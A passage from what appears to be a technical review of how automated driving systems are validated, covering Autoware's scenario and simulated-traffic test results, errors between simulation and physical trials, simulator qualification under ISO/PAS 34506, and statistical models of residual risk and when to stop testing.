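The formula depends on the probability that no failure is hidden near a passed case. Liu and colleagues did not measure this probability, and in the cut-in example they set it to 1. The formula as printed then gives 100% confidence after a single pass, because it averages only over the neighbourhoods of passed cases. The 95% presumably reflects how much of the parameter space those neighbourhoods fill. If so, it measures coverage, and it indicates how safe the car is only if there are in fact no failures near passed cases.

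### Six passes and eight failures

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies. It had also passed six in an earlier version of the study, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2025, but only four were the same:

| Competency | Cases, 2026 | Runs ending in a collision, 2026 | Cases failed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cutting in | 36 | 0% | 14 of 46 |
| Following a car | 40 | 0% | 0 of 40 |
| Car drifting in from the next lane | 36 | 0% | 7 of 46 |
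| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | 51 of 51 |
| Other car turning left across the path | 99 | 55.6% | 21 of 57 |
| Making an unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% | 0 of 53 |
| Other car turning right into the path | 72 | 2.8% | 39 of 72 |
| Making a right turn | 37 | 32.4% | 11 of 37 |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | 26 of 33 |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | 0 of 50 |
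| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | 0 of 40 |
| Other car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% | 55 of 74 |
| Stopped car partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | 0 of 84 |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0% | 0 of 40 |

Autoware did worst when a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crosswalk. It hit the pedestrian in 26 of the 33 cases (78.79%), including seven of the nine low-risk ones. The car was travelling at only 5 metres per second (18 km/h), and some of these pedestrians stepped out more than 20 metres ahead. From the greatest distance, 23.7 metres, steady braking at about 0.5 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in time.

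When Autoware braked in this test, it started braking 1.0 to 3.1 seconds after the pedestrian stepped out. At a marked crosswalk and the same speed, it started braking within 1.5 seconds and hit nobody in 150 runs. Poor detection cannot explain the difference, because Autoware received the pedestrian's position in both tests. The 2025 version of the paper attributes the collisions to Autoware's failure to recognise that a person outside a crosswalk intends to cross.

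Autoware also never steered away from an oncoming car that drifted into its lane. It crashed in 109 of 153 runs. In another 24, the test ended before the cars met, so it crashed in 84% of the 129 runs in which they did meet.

Some of the other collisions are weaker evidence against the software. In 63 of the 165 collisions with a left-turning car, the other car began its turn when Autoware was at the edge of the crossing area or within 1.3 metres of it. Braking could not have prevented these crashes. They seem to have counted as feasible because the grading also allows a car to escape by accelerating.

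The scripted drivers contributed to other collisions. In the right-turn test, Autoware had stopped by the end of 34 of the 36 runs with a collision, while the other car continued at constant speed. In two roundabout cases, Autoware nearly stopped just past the merge point, and a car travelling at about 7 km/h hit it from behind. A real driver might have braked in both situations.

### Testing the assumption about neighbours

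In the competencies Autoware failed, repeated runs of the same case could end differently, so similar cases may not have similar results. In one case with a right-turning car, Autoware crashed without braking in one of three runs and avoided the car in the other two. The time to collision at the start was 1.25 seconds in the run that ended in a crash and 1.26 to 1.28 seconds in the others. In a second case, Autoware crashed twice and got through once.

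A case's risk level was also a poor predictor of failure. With the pedestrian away from a crosswalk, Autoware failed 11 of 15 high-risk cases (73%), 8 of 9 medium-risk cases (89%) and 7 of 9 low-risk cases (78%). It succeeded in the other four high-risk cases because it drove past the crossing point before the pedestrian arrived, which is no evidence that it would stop in an easier case. Li, Sifakis and colleagues found the same problem in other systems.

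Liu and colleagues apply the formula only to competencies with no collisions, so these results do not directly disprove any of the six passes. But the passes depend on an assumption that the same software violated elsewhere. Testers could check that assumption by running new cases between the passed ones, especially where Autoware came closest to a collision.

It is also uncertain how difficult the cut-in cases were. At least 43 of the 108 runs were labelled high-risk, meaning that avoiding a collision should have required braking of more than 4.41 metres per second squared. Yet the results list only two runs that required more than 2. The two calculations evidently use different assumptions, and the paper does not explain the difference. Autoware braked at about 2 metres per second squared in every run, so the test may show little about cut-ins that require hard braking.

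A pass also means only that the cars did not touch. Autoware passed the car-following test by staying a median of 8.5 seconds behind the other car, while Liu and colleagues treat 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal. In one of the cases with a stopped car, it drove past with 24 centimetres to spare. Because excessive caution can cause rear-end crashes, the study grades such behaviour separately, from aggressive to ultra-conservative, which gives developers more information than a pass does.

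Another reason for doubt is that the results changed between the two versions of the study. Failures with a right-turning car fell from 39 of 72 cases to 3 of 72, while failures when merging into a roundabout rose from 0 of 40 to 4 of 40. Changes to Autoware, the simulator or the test definitions could have caused these differences, but the October paper does not say which. A regulator would need to know, because Autoware would have been certified for unprotected left turns under the 2025 version but not under the 2026 version.

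### About 3,500 laps of simulated traffic

For the continuous-environment test, Liu and colleagues used TeraSim, the simulator from Sun and colleagues, to fill a copy of Mcity with traffic calibrated to Michigan crash records. Autoware drove around 3,500 laps, which took about 936 hours on several cloud servers. Each lap started with different traffic and ended when Autoware finished it or crashed.

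According to the 2025 version, the researchers made crashes more common by multiplying the probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000, up to a limit of 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. The 0.01 limit kept the less common locations from taking up too many of the simulated crashes. The researchers then reweighted the results to recover the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. The human benchmark is one every 333,000 miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often. Human drivers crash 65 times as often at the Ann Arbor roundabout as they do statewide. If the same were true at Mcity, Autoware's rate would still be about 15 times theirs. If the simulated drivers had been more careless, Autoware would probably have crashed more often too.

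The crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ leaves out some of Autoware's failures. According to the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which the simulation or Autoware behaved abnormally, for instance when the car got stuck, but they do not report how many. These exclusions matter because a car stuck in a roundabout is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

### Three faults, one of them new to the developers

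The laps exposed the three faults that Liu and colleagues describe in most detail. The first occurred in a small roundabout when an entering car edged into Autoware's path. Autoware planned a new route around it, hit a software error and stayed where it was. The fault appeared only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The researchers reported it to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

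The second fault was that Autoware did not yield to aggressive drivers. When it had the right of way, it reacted to a car from a lower-priority lane only after that car had entered its path, which led to several crashes in roundabouts. Liu and colleagues accept that a car with priority may reasonably keep going, but argue that it should slow down for a driver who shows no sign of stopping. They do not say whether the developers already knew about this behaviour.

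The third fault was the prediction error in which Autoware did not account for another car's red light and stopped halfway through a left turn. The Autoware manual already listed this limitation, so the laps had not uncovered an unknown unsafe scenario in the sense of ISO 21448.

The roundabout error is therefore the only one of the three that the study shows was new to the developers, and it is good evidence for continuous testing. The scenario half included 222 runs with a car merging into a roundabout, but each ended once a collision was no longer possible, so a car that froze afterward would have passed. A longer scenario could catch the error, but someone would have to think of extending it and choose the right positions.

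The scenario tests did reveal the second fault, since Autoware crashed in 45.9% of those same 222 runs. They also revealed the pedestrian collisions. The study's description suggests that the simulated traffic in the laps contained only vehicles, and all four crash types in its examples (head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end) are between vehicles. If so, the laps could not have revealed pedestrian collisions, and the estimate of one crash every 332 miles leaves out the situation that Autoware handled worst.

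### The track trials

Liu and colleagues also tried both methods on real cars at Mcity. For the scenario tests, they used a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which a driver has to supervise. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child, and the Tesla could drive over the platforms without damage. The only equipment the researchers added to the Tesla was a precise GPS receiver, which triggered the platforms to start moving.

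The Tesla faced two of the situations that Autoware had handled badly, a car turning left across its path and a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It passed all ten cases, five per situation, at about 20 mph. These results show that outsiders can run the test on a commercial car, and that a car using its own sensors can pass at least some of these cases. They provide much less evidence about how often the Tesla would fail. If the cases were independent random samples, five passes in one situation would show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability in that situation is below 45%.

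In the continuous test, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove around the empty track among virtual cars. In one run, a virtual driver ran a red light, and Autoware braked but still collided. The researchers describe the crashes as consistent with the simulation, but they don't report the number of laps or a crash rate, so the trial can't be used to check the simulation's figure of 3.01 × 10⁻³.

This method also needs more access than the Tesla test did. Testers have to send the virtual cars' positions to the driving software or add the cars to its camera images. An outside assessor would find it very hard to do either with a commercial car without the maker's help, even though the framework treats the car as a black box.

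### How far the comparison goes

The study's main results come from one open-source system, Autoware, on one small site whose arterial road is only 1,000 feet long. Liu and colleagues say Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. The tests also bypassed perception, and the whole system would probably do worse with perception included.

Autoware also crashes too often for its results to show whether the continuous test can measure the crash rate of a safe system. A reasonably precise estimate requires about 30 crashes. Plain sampling would produce that many in only about 10,000 simulated miles at Autoware's rate, but would need 10 million miles for a car as safe as the human benchmark. The evidence that reweighting works for such rare crashes comes from the simpler highway models in earlier work by Feng and colleagues.

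The lap count, computing time and crash rate are identical in the 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper, so the researchers apparently did not repeat the continuous test, although many of the scenario results changed. If an Autoware update caused those changes, the October paper compares two different versions of the software.

The researchers also promote the method. In an opinion piece in The Hill, Mcity staff urged the car industry and the US road-safety regulator to support competency tests and presented their own two-part test as the solution. The results may still be right, but an independent team should reproduce them before regulators rely on the certificates.

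The study also does not show which kind of test finds more faults for the same effort. The scenario tests took about 2,350 short runs and the continuous tests about 3,500 laps, but Liu and colleagues give the computing time only for the laps. A fair comparison would run both methods for the same number of hours on the same version of Autoware, then trace the failures to their causes, as Kim and colleagues did with Apollo. It would also count the time engineers spent designing the 14 scenarios and calibrating the town's traffic for the continuous tests.

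## Whether simulated results hold on the road

An ADS can pass a test in simulation that the real car would fail, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls false confidence. It can also fail a simulated test that the real car would pass, which the paper calls a false alarm. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can put a car with a dangerous fault on the road.

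### Where the errors come from

| Source of error | How it can hide a real failure | How it can create a false one | How testers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The simulated camera has no glare, so the ADS sees a pedestrian it would miss on the road | Unfamiliar textures make the ADS miss an obstacle | Compare simulated and real images, and what the ADS detects in each |
| Vehicle physics | The simulated brakes respond too quickly | The simulated car turns too sharply and leaves its lane | Send both cars the same commands and compare their paths |
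| Other road users | Simulated drivers always make room | A replayed car does not brake for the ADS | Compare speeds, gaps and near misses with recorded traffic |
| Mix of situations | Wet nights are too rare in the tests | Sharp cut-ins are too common, which inflates the crash rate | Compare how often each situation occurs with recordings from the ODD |

A simulated sensor can make a test less realistic by being more accurate than the real one. For *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving* (2019), Wagner, Groh and colleagues recorded an automated car at 100 km/h as another car cut in and braked, then re-simulated the event. A precise satellite-positioning system showed that the automated car's sensors had placed the other car about 1.4 metres too far away. The simulator gave the driving software exact positions, so the other car appeared closer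 than it had on the road, and the software could react differently. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, a 1.4-metre difference changes the warning time by 0.28 seconds. The researchers proposed adding the measured sensor error to the simulation.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured errors in vehicle physics by sending the same steering commands to a small physical car and its simulated copy. The simulated car's turning radius was 45% too short on left turns but only 14% too short on right turns, so a check that used only right turns would have missed most of the error. The researchers suspect that the model had been calibrated on right turns.

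Track tests can check sensor data and vehicle physics, but they reveal little about how people drive, because the other road users are dummies, scripted vehicles or absent. They also don't show how often each situation arises. Testers need recordings of real traffic for both, so the comparisons below with physical cars cover only part of the problem.

### Early comparisons with physical cars

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three neural networks that steer from camera images. They added digital fog, blur, noise and other corruptions to the images, and ran each of 285 combinations of network and corruption for one lap in simulation and one lap with a 1:16-scale car on an 11-metre track. They scored each lap by how badly and how early the car left the road.

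The scores matched in 165 cases (58%). The physical car did worse in 76 (27%) and the simulated car in 44 (15%). Another 36 cases used adversarial attacks, small image changes calculated to mislead a network. The scores matched in 20 of these, and the simulated car did worse in the other 16. The direction of the error depends on the disturbance, so testers can't correct for it with one fixed safety margin.

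An exact match of scores is a strict standard. Judged only on pass or fail, simulation and track agreed in about 85% of the corruption cases, as calculated from the researchers' counts. But most laps failed both in simulation and on the track, and two unrelated sets of results with the same failure rates would agree about 59% of the time. Of the 86 laps that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the track, which is a more useful figure for safety.

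The simulated and physical cars used separately trained networks, and each case was run for only one lap, so some mismatches may be due to differences between the networks or to chance rather than to the simulator's errors. The results did suggest a way to choose physical tests. If the researchers had repeated only the simulated passes in which the network was unusually uncertain, they would have run 42 physical tests instead of 86 and still found 21 of the 25 failures.

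Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, had already made a comparison with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions, of which 2% brought the car too close to the pedestrian. They then chose seven versions and drove them 23 times on a track in California:

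| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

Simulation was a good way to find dangerous cases, and one of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision. But the 62.5% figure comes from only eight runs. Even if they were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 92%.

Safe simulations were far more common than unsafe ones, so the 6.7% is less reassuring than it looks. If the same percentages applied to all 1,294 versions, about 16 unsafe track runs would come from versions that failed in simulation and about 85 from versions that passed. The 85 is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs, including the unsafe one, came from cases deliberately chosen close to known failures. Even so, a small error rate among simulated passes can account for most of the unsafe track runs.

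### When simulators disagree

A flaky test gives different results when testers repeat it without changing anything. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and tasks running in parallel among the causes. The driving software can also behave differently from run to run. Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four of their track runs five times each and got different paths. Their simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo, the driving software, or from its connection to the simulator.

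Flakiness limits how often even a perfect simulator's results can match road results. If an ADS fails a test in half of all runs, both on the road and in simulation, one road run and one simulated run will agree only 50% of the time. If it fails in 10% of runs, they will agree 82% of the time. Testers therefore need to repeat each test both on the road and in simulation and compare the failure rates.

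Different simulators can also give different results for the same test. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes a study of a pedestrian-detection system in which results from the simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC showed low agreement. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) favours tests on which simulators agree, on the reasoning that these are less likely to be flaky. *SimFusion* (2026) combines simple simulators that need little computing power with detailed ones. In experiments on Autoware and another driving system, it re-ran scenarios in the detailed simulators whenever the outcomes were inconsistent.

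Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence that a result holds on the road than agreement with a physical car. If neither simulator models glare, neither will reveal that glare blinds an ADS. If only one models it, keeping only the tests on which they agree could discard a real failure. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise warn that the reported benefits of using several simulators do not establish agreement with physical results.

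### Finding which part of the simulation is wrong

The 2025 experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues separated sensor errors from errors in vehicle physics by replacing one part of the simulation at a time. In their vehicle-in-the-loop tests, a small physical car drove using simulated sensor data. In their mixed-reality tests, it used its real sensors, with virtual objects added to the data. They compared both with full simulation and fully physical tests, for a driving system that used a camera and another that used lidar. The table shows failed runs out of the total:

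| System and course | Physical test | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on straights | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3/3 | 0/3 | – | 3/3 |
| Lidar, obstacles on straights | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Lidar, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
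| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | 0/3 | – | 0/3 |

Full simulation matched the physical failure rate in three of the six rows. On the bend, simulation gave five false alarms for the camera system, which had learned from real images. Switching to a physical car while keeping the simulated images did not help, so the images were the likely cause. In the unfamiliar room, the same system passed every simulated run but failed every physical one.

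The lidar system's failures on the bend also did not appear in simulation. When the researchers gave that system the exact positions of the obstacles, the physical car passed all eight runs. The failures had come from perception, which the simulated lidar made too easy. A test that supplies exact positions, like Liu and colleagues' tests of Autoware, would not have revealed them either.

Mixed reality matched the physical failure rate in every row. Some agreement was to be expected because most of the sensor data was real, and eight runs are too few to distinguish reliably between failure rates of 25% and 50%. The method needs a physical car and a track, and runs only in real time, so it can't replace millions of simulated tests. The researchers say their small car and simple graphics may have exaggerated the gap, though they expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators.

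### Reconstructed and generated camera scenes

Newer simulators use real images to reduce errors in simulated sensor data. Neural rendering reconstructs a street from recordings and draws it from new viewpoints. Other neural networks generate new scenes or make simulated images look like photographs. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, six used neural rendering to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, 14 used diffusion models and 12 used generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to produce output that a second network classifies as real.

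Stocco and colleagues found good evidence that translated images can keep the information a car needs. They made simulated images of their track look real, then used them to train a network to estimate the car's position across the lane. On real photographs, the network's average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the track's width. This result covers only lane position on one track, so it does not show that an ADS would react correctly to a generated pedestrian.

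Many studies score simulated images by how closely they resemble real ones, but a better score does not necessarily make the test result more accurate. According to the review, better images may not change how the vehicle drives, and a small timing error can change the result of a test close to the braking limit. To trace an error from the image to the outcome, researchers would need to compare the sensor data, the ADS's behaviour, the vehicle's motion and the safety result. Only three of the 235 studies measured all four, and only 34 measured any safety result, such as collisions.

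The review calls for new benchmarks that pair simulated runs with physical ones and count both hidden failures and false alarms. Until a generated world has been compared with physical runs this way, its realistic images are weak evidence that its test results hold on the road.

### Risk estimation fidelity

A simulator can get individual runs wrong and still give about the right failure rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define risk estimation fidelity to measure this. If r is the failure rate estimated from road scenarios and s is the rate estimated from simulated ones, the simulator passes when

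P(|s − r| < ε) > 1 − α.

Testers choose the tolerance ε and the permitted chance of error α. In the researchers' invented example, ε is 0.02 and α is 0.05, so the estimates must have a probability above 0.95 of lying within two percentage points of each other. Near misses count as failures. The car has 17 in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%), a difference of −0.0115. The standard deviation of that difference is

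σ = √(0.034 × 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0088.

If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, the probability of agreement is

Φ((0.02 + 0.0115) / 0.0088) − Φ((−0.02 + 0.0115) / 0.0088) ≈ 0.83.

The simulator fails, so the team first runs more simulations and then improves the simulator:

| Simulator | Scenarios | Near misses | Rate | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
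| Original | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 0.83 |
| Original | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 0.91 |
| Improved | 2,000 | 58 | 2.90% | Just over 0.95 |

The improved simulator passes because its rate is only half a percentage point below the road rate, so random variation is now much less likely to make the difference exceed two points. Running more simulations helps less, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. The rise to 0.91 was mostly luck, because the extra runs contained more near misses. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the number of runs would have raised the probability only to 0.84.

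The original simulator could also pass without improvement. At the same rates, about 2,100 road scenarios would be enough, because its known error of 1.15 percentage points is within the tolerance. A pass therefore means the error is probably within the tolerance, which here is more than half the road rate.

The example ends with 50,000 runs of the improved simulator, which give a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulator's own near-miss rate. The road estimate of 3.4% falls outside that interval. More runs would narrow the interval but would not make the simulator more accurate.

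### Why matching near misses is not enough

If an ADS crashes in one road scenario in 100,000 and never in simulation, the rates differ by only 0.00001. That is far less than the tolerance of 0.02, so a simulator in which crashes were impossible could meet the definition. Checking a tolerance small enough for crashes would require enough road driving to measure the crash rate, and testers use simulation to avoid that driving. At a rate of one crash in 100,000 scenarios, 500 road scenarios would have a 99.5% chance of containing no crash.

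A simulator that is right about near misses may still be wrong about crashes, because a near miss may need only moderate braking, while a crash may depend on how the tyres grip at their limit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bell-curve calculation fails for rare events. They suggest combining the test results with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built it, but leave the method to future work.

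Simulated and physical tests can also have matching failure rates but completely different failures, as Zhao and colleagues note. For example, in the 2025 experiment with the small car, 7 of the 29 physical runs failed across both driving systems, compared with 5 of the 29 in full simulation, but neither system failed on the same course in both settings. An engineer using the simulation would have tried to fix the camera system on the bend, where the physical car had no problem, and missed the seven real failures.

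The definition also treats simulating too many failures as just as bad as simulating too few. Zhao and colleagues suggest changing this, because a false alarm may be tolerable but a missed hazard can be catastrophic.

Another approach uses an imperfect simulator to make a road estimate more precise. *Sim2Val* (2025) starts with tests that have both a road result and a simulated one, then adds many that have only a simulated result. In its simplest form, the method calculates

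road estimate = average road result + β × (average of the simulation-only results − average simulated result in the paired tests).

The factor β reflects how closely the road and simulated results vary together. A constant error in the simulator cancels out in the subtraction. With the best β and unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of its original value, so testers need about a third as many road tests. With a correlation of 0.3, they need 91% as many. The method offers little help with crashes if none of the paired road tests contains one, because testers then have no correlation to measure.

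### What ISO/PAS 34506 can certify

Until recently, testers had no internationally agreed way to judge a simulator. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, ISO has released ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a standard for qualifying virtual test environments. Researchers from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work. The standard qualifies an environment based on its performance, the process used to develop it, and how testers use it.

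All three matter, because a simulator can do well on one and badly on another. It might reproduce braking accurately on dry roads, but its developer might not record which version produced which result. A well-built and accurate simulator can also give misleading results if testers use it for snow after checking it only on dry roads.

Qualifying a simulator can give makers and regulators a shared basis for trusting it for a stated purpose, but it does not certify that a car is safe. According to Highways News, qualification can support the evidence for approval under UN Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. An accurate simulator can still be used to run a poor set of tests, and qualifying it does not supply the missing road evidence about rare crashes.

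The scope of a qualification depends on what the assessors compared. The 2026 review gives the example of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, whose virtual tests allow idealised perception. Passing the checks for those tests does not show whether the car's cameras would detect a pedestrian in fog. Newer kinds of simulation may also need further rules. Daniel Quirke of the self-driving company Wayve, which contributed to the standard, welcomed it but said he looked forward to it covering the latest simulation methods.

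A qualification can also become outdated. The review warns that retraining the ADS, replacing a sensor model or updating the simulator can change which errors matter. Repeating every physical comparison after each update would remove much of the benefit of simulation, so the review recommends research into how to tell which earlier results still apply and which comparisons testers need to repeat.

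## What passed tests say about the remaining risk

An ADS that passes 99.8% of its tests may still fail in about 1% of the situations it meets in use, even if the simulator is perfectly accurate. The two figures differ because test suites rarely contain situations in the proportions that occur on the road. Zhao and colleagues therefore define the probability of failure per scenario as the chance that the ADS fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. In principle, testers could calculate it by adding up the probabilities of all the concrete scenarios in which the ADS fails. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or another event, as long as testers use the same definition throughout.

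Nobody can list every failing scenario, so testers combine results by type:

overall failure probability = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

Here fᵢ is the failure rate within logical scenario i, and sᵢ is that scenario's share of everything the car meets. In this invented example, a failure is a near miss:

| Type of scenario | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share in use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
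| Car cutting in | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Car ahead braking | 3,500 | 7 | 0.2% | 50% | 0.10% |
| Unprotected left turn | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 40% | 0.80% |
| All | 10,000 | 23 | 0.23% | 100% | 0.91% |

The ADS passed 99.77% of its tests, but on the road it would have a near miss in about one scenario in 110. That is four times the rate in the tests, because left turns make up 40% of its driving and only 5% of the tests.

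A wrong profile can hide the problem again. Suppose the team took its shares from recordings made mostly on main roads, and got 25% cut-ins, 70% braking and 5% left turns. The same test results would then give an estimate of 0.265%, less than a third of the true figure. Running more tests would not correct this, because the error is in the shares.

More tests would narrow the estimate of the left-turn failure rate. Ten failures in 500 tests are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 3.6%, so left turns could contribute between 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The most precise overall estimate from 10,000 tests would come from using nearly 70% of them on left turns.

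The formula also requires each fᵢ to reflect how often the cases within that type occur. If the ten failures came from a search for the worst left turns, testers would have to reweight them before using the formula. The sum leaves out any type that nobody has listed.

### When random driving finds more faults

Tests can also reduce the risk, because engineers repair the faults that the tests expose. Zhao and colleagues ask whether designed scenarios reduce it more than the same number of scenarios met at random in ordinary driving. They adapt a model from *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998), which compares software testing methods by the probability of failure that remains after repairs.

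Suppose the ADS has a single fault, which causes a failure in a random scenario with probability q. If any test exposes the fault, engineers remove it and the failure probability drops to zero. After t random scenarios, the expected failure probability is

q(1 − q)ᵗ.

With q = 0.0001 and 10,000 scenarios, random driving misses the fault with a probability of 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Now suppose testers divide the 10,000 tests equally among 100 types of scenario, and the fault occurs in only one type. Within that type, they sample cases as often as the cases occur on the road. Each of the 100 tests there exposes the fault with probability q divided by the type's share of driving:

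| Faulty type's share of driving | Chance that a test of that type fails | Expected failures, random driving | Expected failures, equal allocation | Chance of missing the fault, random driving | Chance of missing the fault, equal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.00003 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.05% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.95 |

If the faulty type is rare, random driving reaches it only about ten times, and equal allocation tests it 100 times. If the type makes up a fifth of all driving, random driving reaches it about 2,000 times, while equal allocation still tests it only 100 times and spends the other 9,900 tests where there is nothing to find. (In this case the text of the 2025 paper has the result the wrong way round, but its formulas and the 1998 original agree with the table.)

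Testers don't know in advance which row applies. If they ran 5,000 tests of each kind, their probability of missing the fault would be 0.003 if it were in the rare type and 0.59 if it were in the common one. They could also search for dangerous cases within each type. In the last row, the search would match random driving only if it picked failing cases about 20 times as often as they occur in traffic. Frankl and colleagues show that, for small probabilities, designed tests are worthwhile only if they improve the chance of exposing the fault by more than they raise the cost of a test.

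The model assumes that testers notice every failure, that tests are independent, and that a repair removes the whole fault without creating another. In practice, an engineer who sees the car brake late when another car cuts in might correct its response to cars but leave the same weakness with pedestrians. Frankl and colleagues therefore avoid the word "fault" and use "failure region" for the set of inputs that a particular change fixes. Their model also assumes that the same input always gives the same result, which is often untrue of an ADS.

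### Why fixing many faults may barely reduce the risk

With several faults, the expected failure probability is the sum of what each one leaves behind. Frankl and colleagues give an example with 20 faults, each in its own part of the input range. One causes a failure in 1 use in 1,000, and each of the other 19 in 1 use in 10,000. Designed tests are good at exposing the large fault but almost never expose the small ones:

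| Tests run | Failure probability after designed tests | Failure probability after random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

Designed tests do better at first, because they usually remove the large fault early. After that they achieve almost nothing, while random tests keep removing small faults. The better method therefore depends on how many tests the team can run and which faults are left.

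Frankl and colleagues also describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing faults that hardly matter in use. Suppose an ADS has one fault that causes a failure in 1 scenario in 10,000, and 1,000 other faults that each cause a failure in 1 scenario in a billion. Fixing all 1,000 rare faults would reduce the failure probability by only 1%. Koopman's heavy-tail argument concerns the opposite case, in which the rare faults together cause most of the failures.

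Many software faults cause errors only very rarely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao and colleagues put the share in IBM's systems at over 60%. Faults that cause errors more often tend to appear first, so each further repair usually improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

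These calculations treat all failures as equally bad, and accounting for severity can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one fault scrapes a bumper in 1 scenario in 100,000, and another kills a pedestrian in 1 in 10 million. If each mile brings one scenario, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 40 scrapes a week and a death every two and a half weeks. The second fault would cause only about 1% of the failures, but its death rate would be about nine times that of human drivers. Frankl and colleagues suggest applying their model separately to each level of severity, so that testers don't overlook a lethal fault because scrapes are far more common.

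### When to stop testing

Testers can stop when they reach a coverage target, but reaching it does not limit the risk that remains. Hauer and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether every type of scenario has appeared, but it has the same limitation because it does not specify how many tests each type needs.

Cui and colleagues would stop testing when, over a recent series of valid runs, coverage has almost stopped growing, few new kinds of failure have appeared, and the confidence interval for the failure rate is narrow. They also require few simulator artefacts and no unexplained gaps in the required bins. A car that steadily fails in 10% of runs could meet all these conditions, because a narrow interval shows only that the estimate is precise. The rule helps testers decide when more runs would teach them little, but deciding whether to release the car also requires a limit on the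 failure rate.

*STADS* (2018), a paper on fuzzing ordinary software, bases its rule on the Good-Turing estimate. In one example, after a day and 125 million test inputs, 95 paths through the program had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 95 in 125 million, or about 8 in 10 million. If none of the known paths crashes, the next input is no more likely to cause a crash than to take a new path. For an ADS, this would put an upper limit on the risk on the road only if the test scenarios came from the operational profile and every scenario of a type had the same outcome.

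ISO 21448 includes an example of a rule based on the failure rate itself, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* sets out as a hypothesis test. Testers choose an acceptable rate A and a permitted chance α of passing a system that is worse. They then drive a distance of

−ln(α) / A

without a failure, the same calculation that gave 275 million miles. If a failure occurs first, the system fails the test, and testers cannot simply drive further to make up for it. Suppose they accept a clean run at 5% risk of error, but otherwise extend the test to the distance that would allow one failure. A system exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Testers can allow for extra attempts, but they have to plan them before they see the results.

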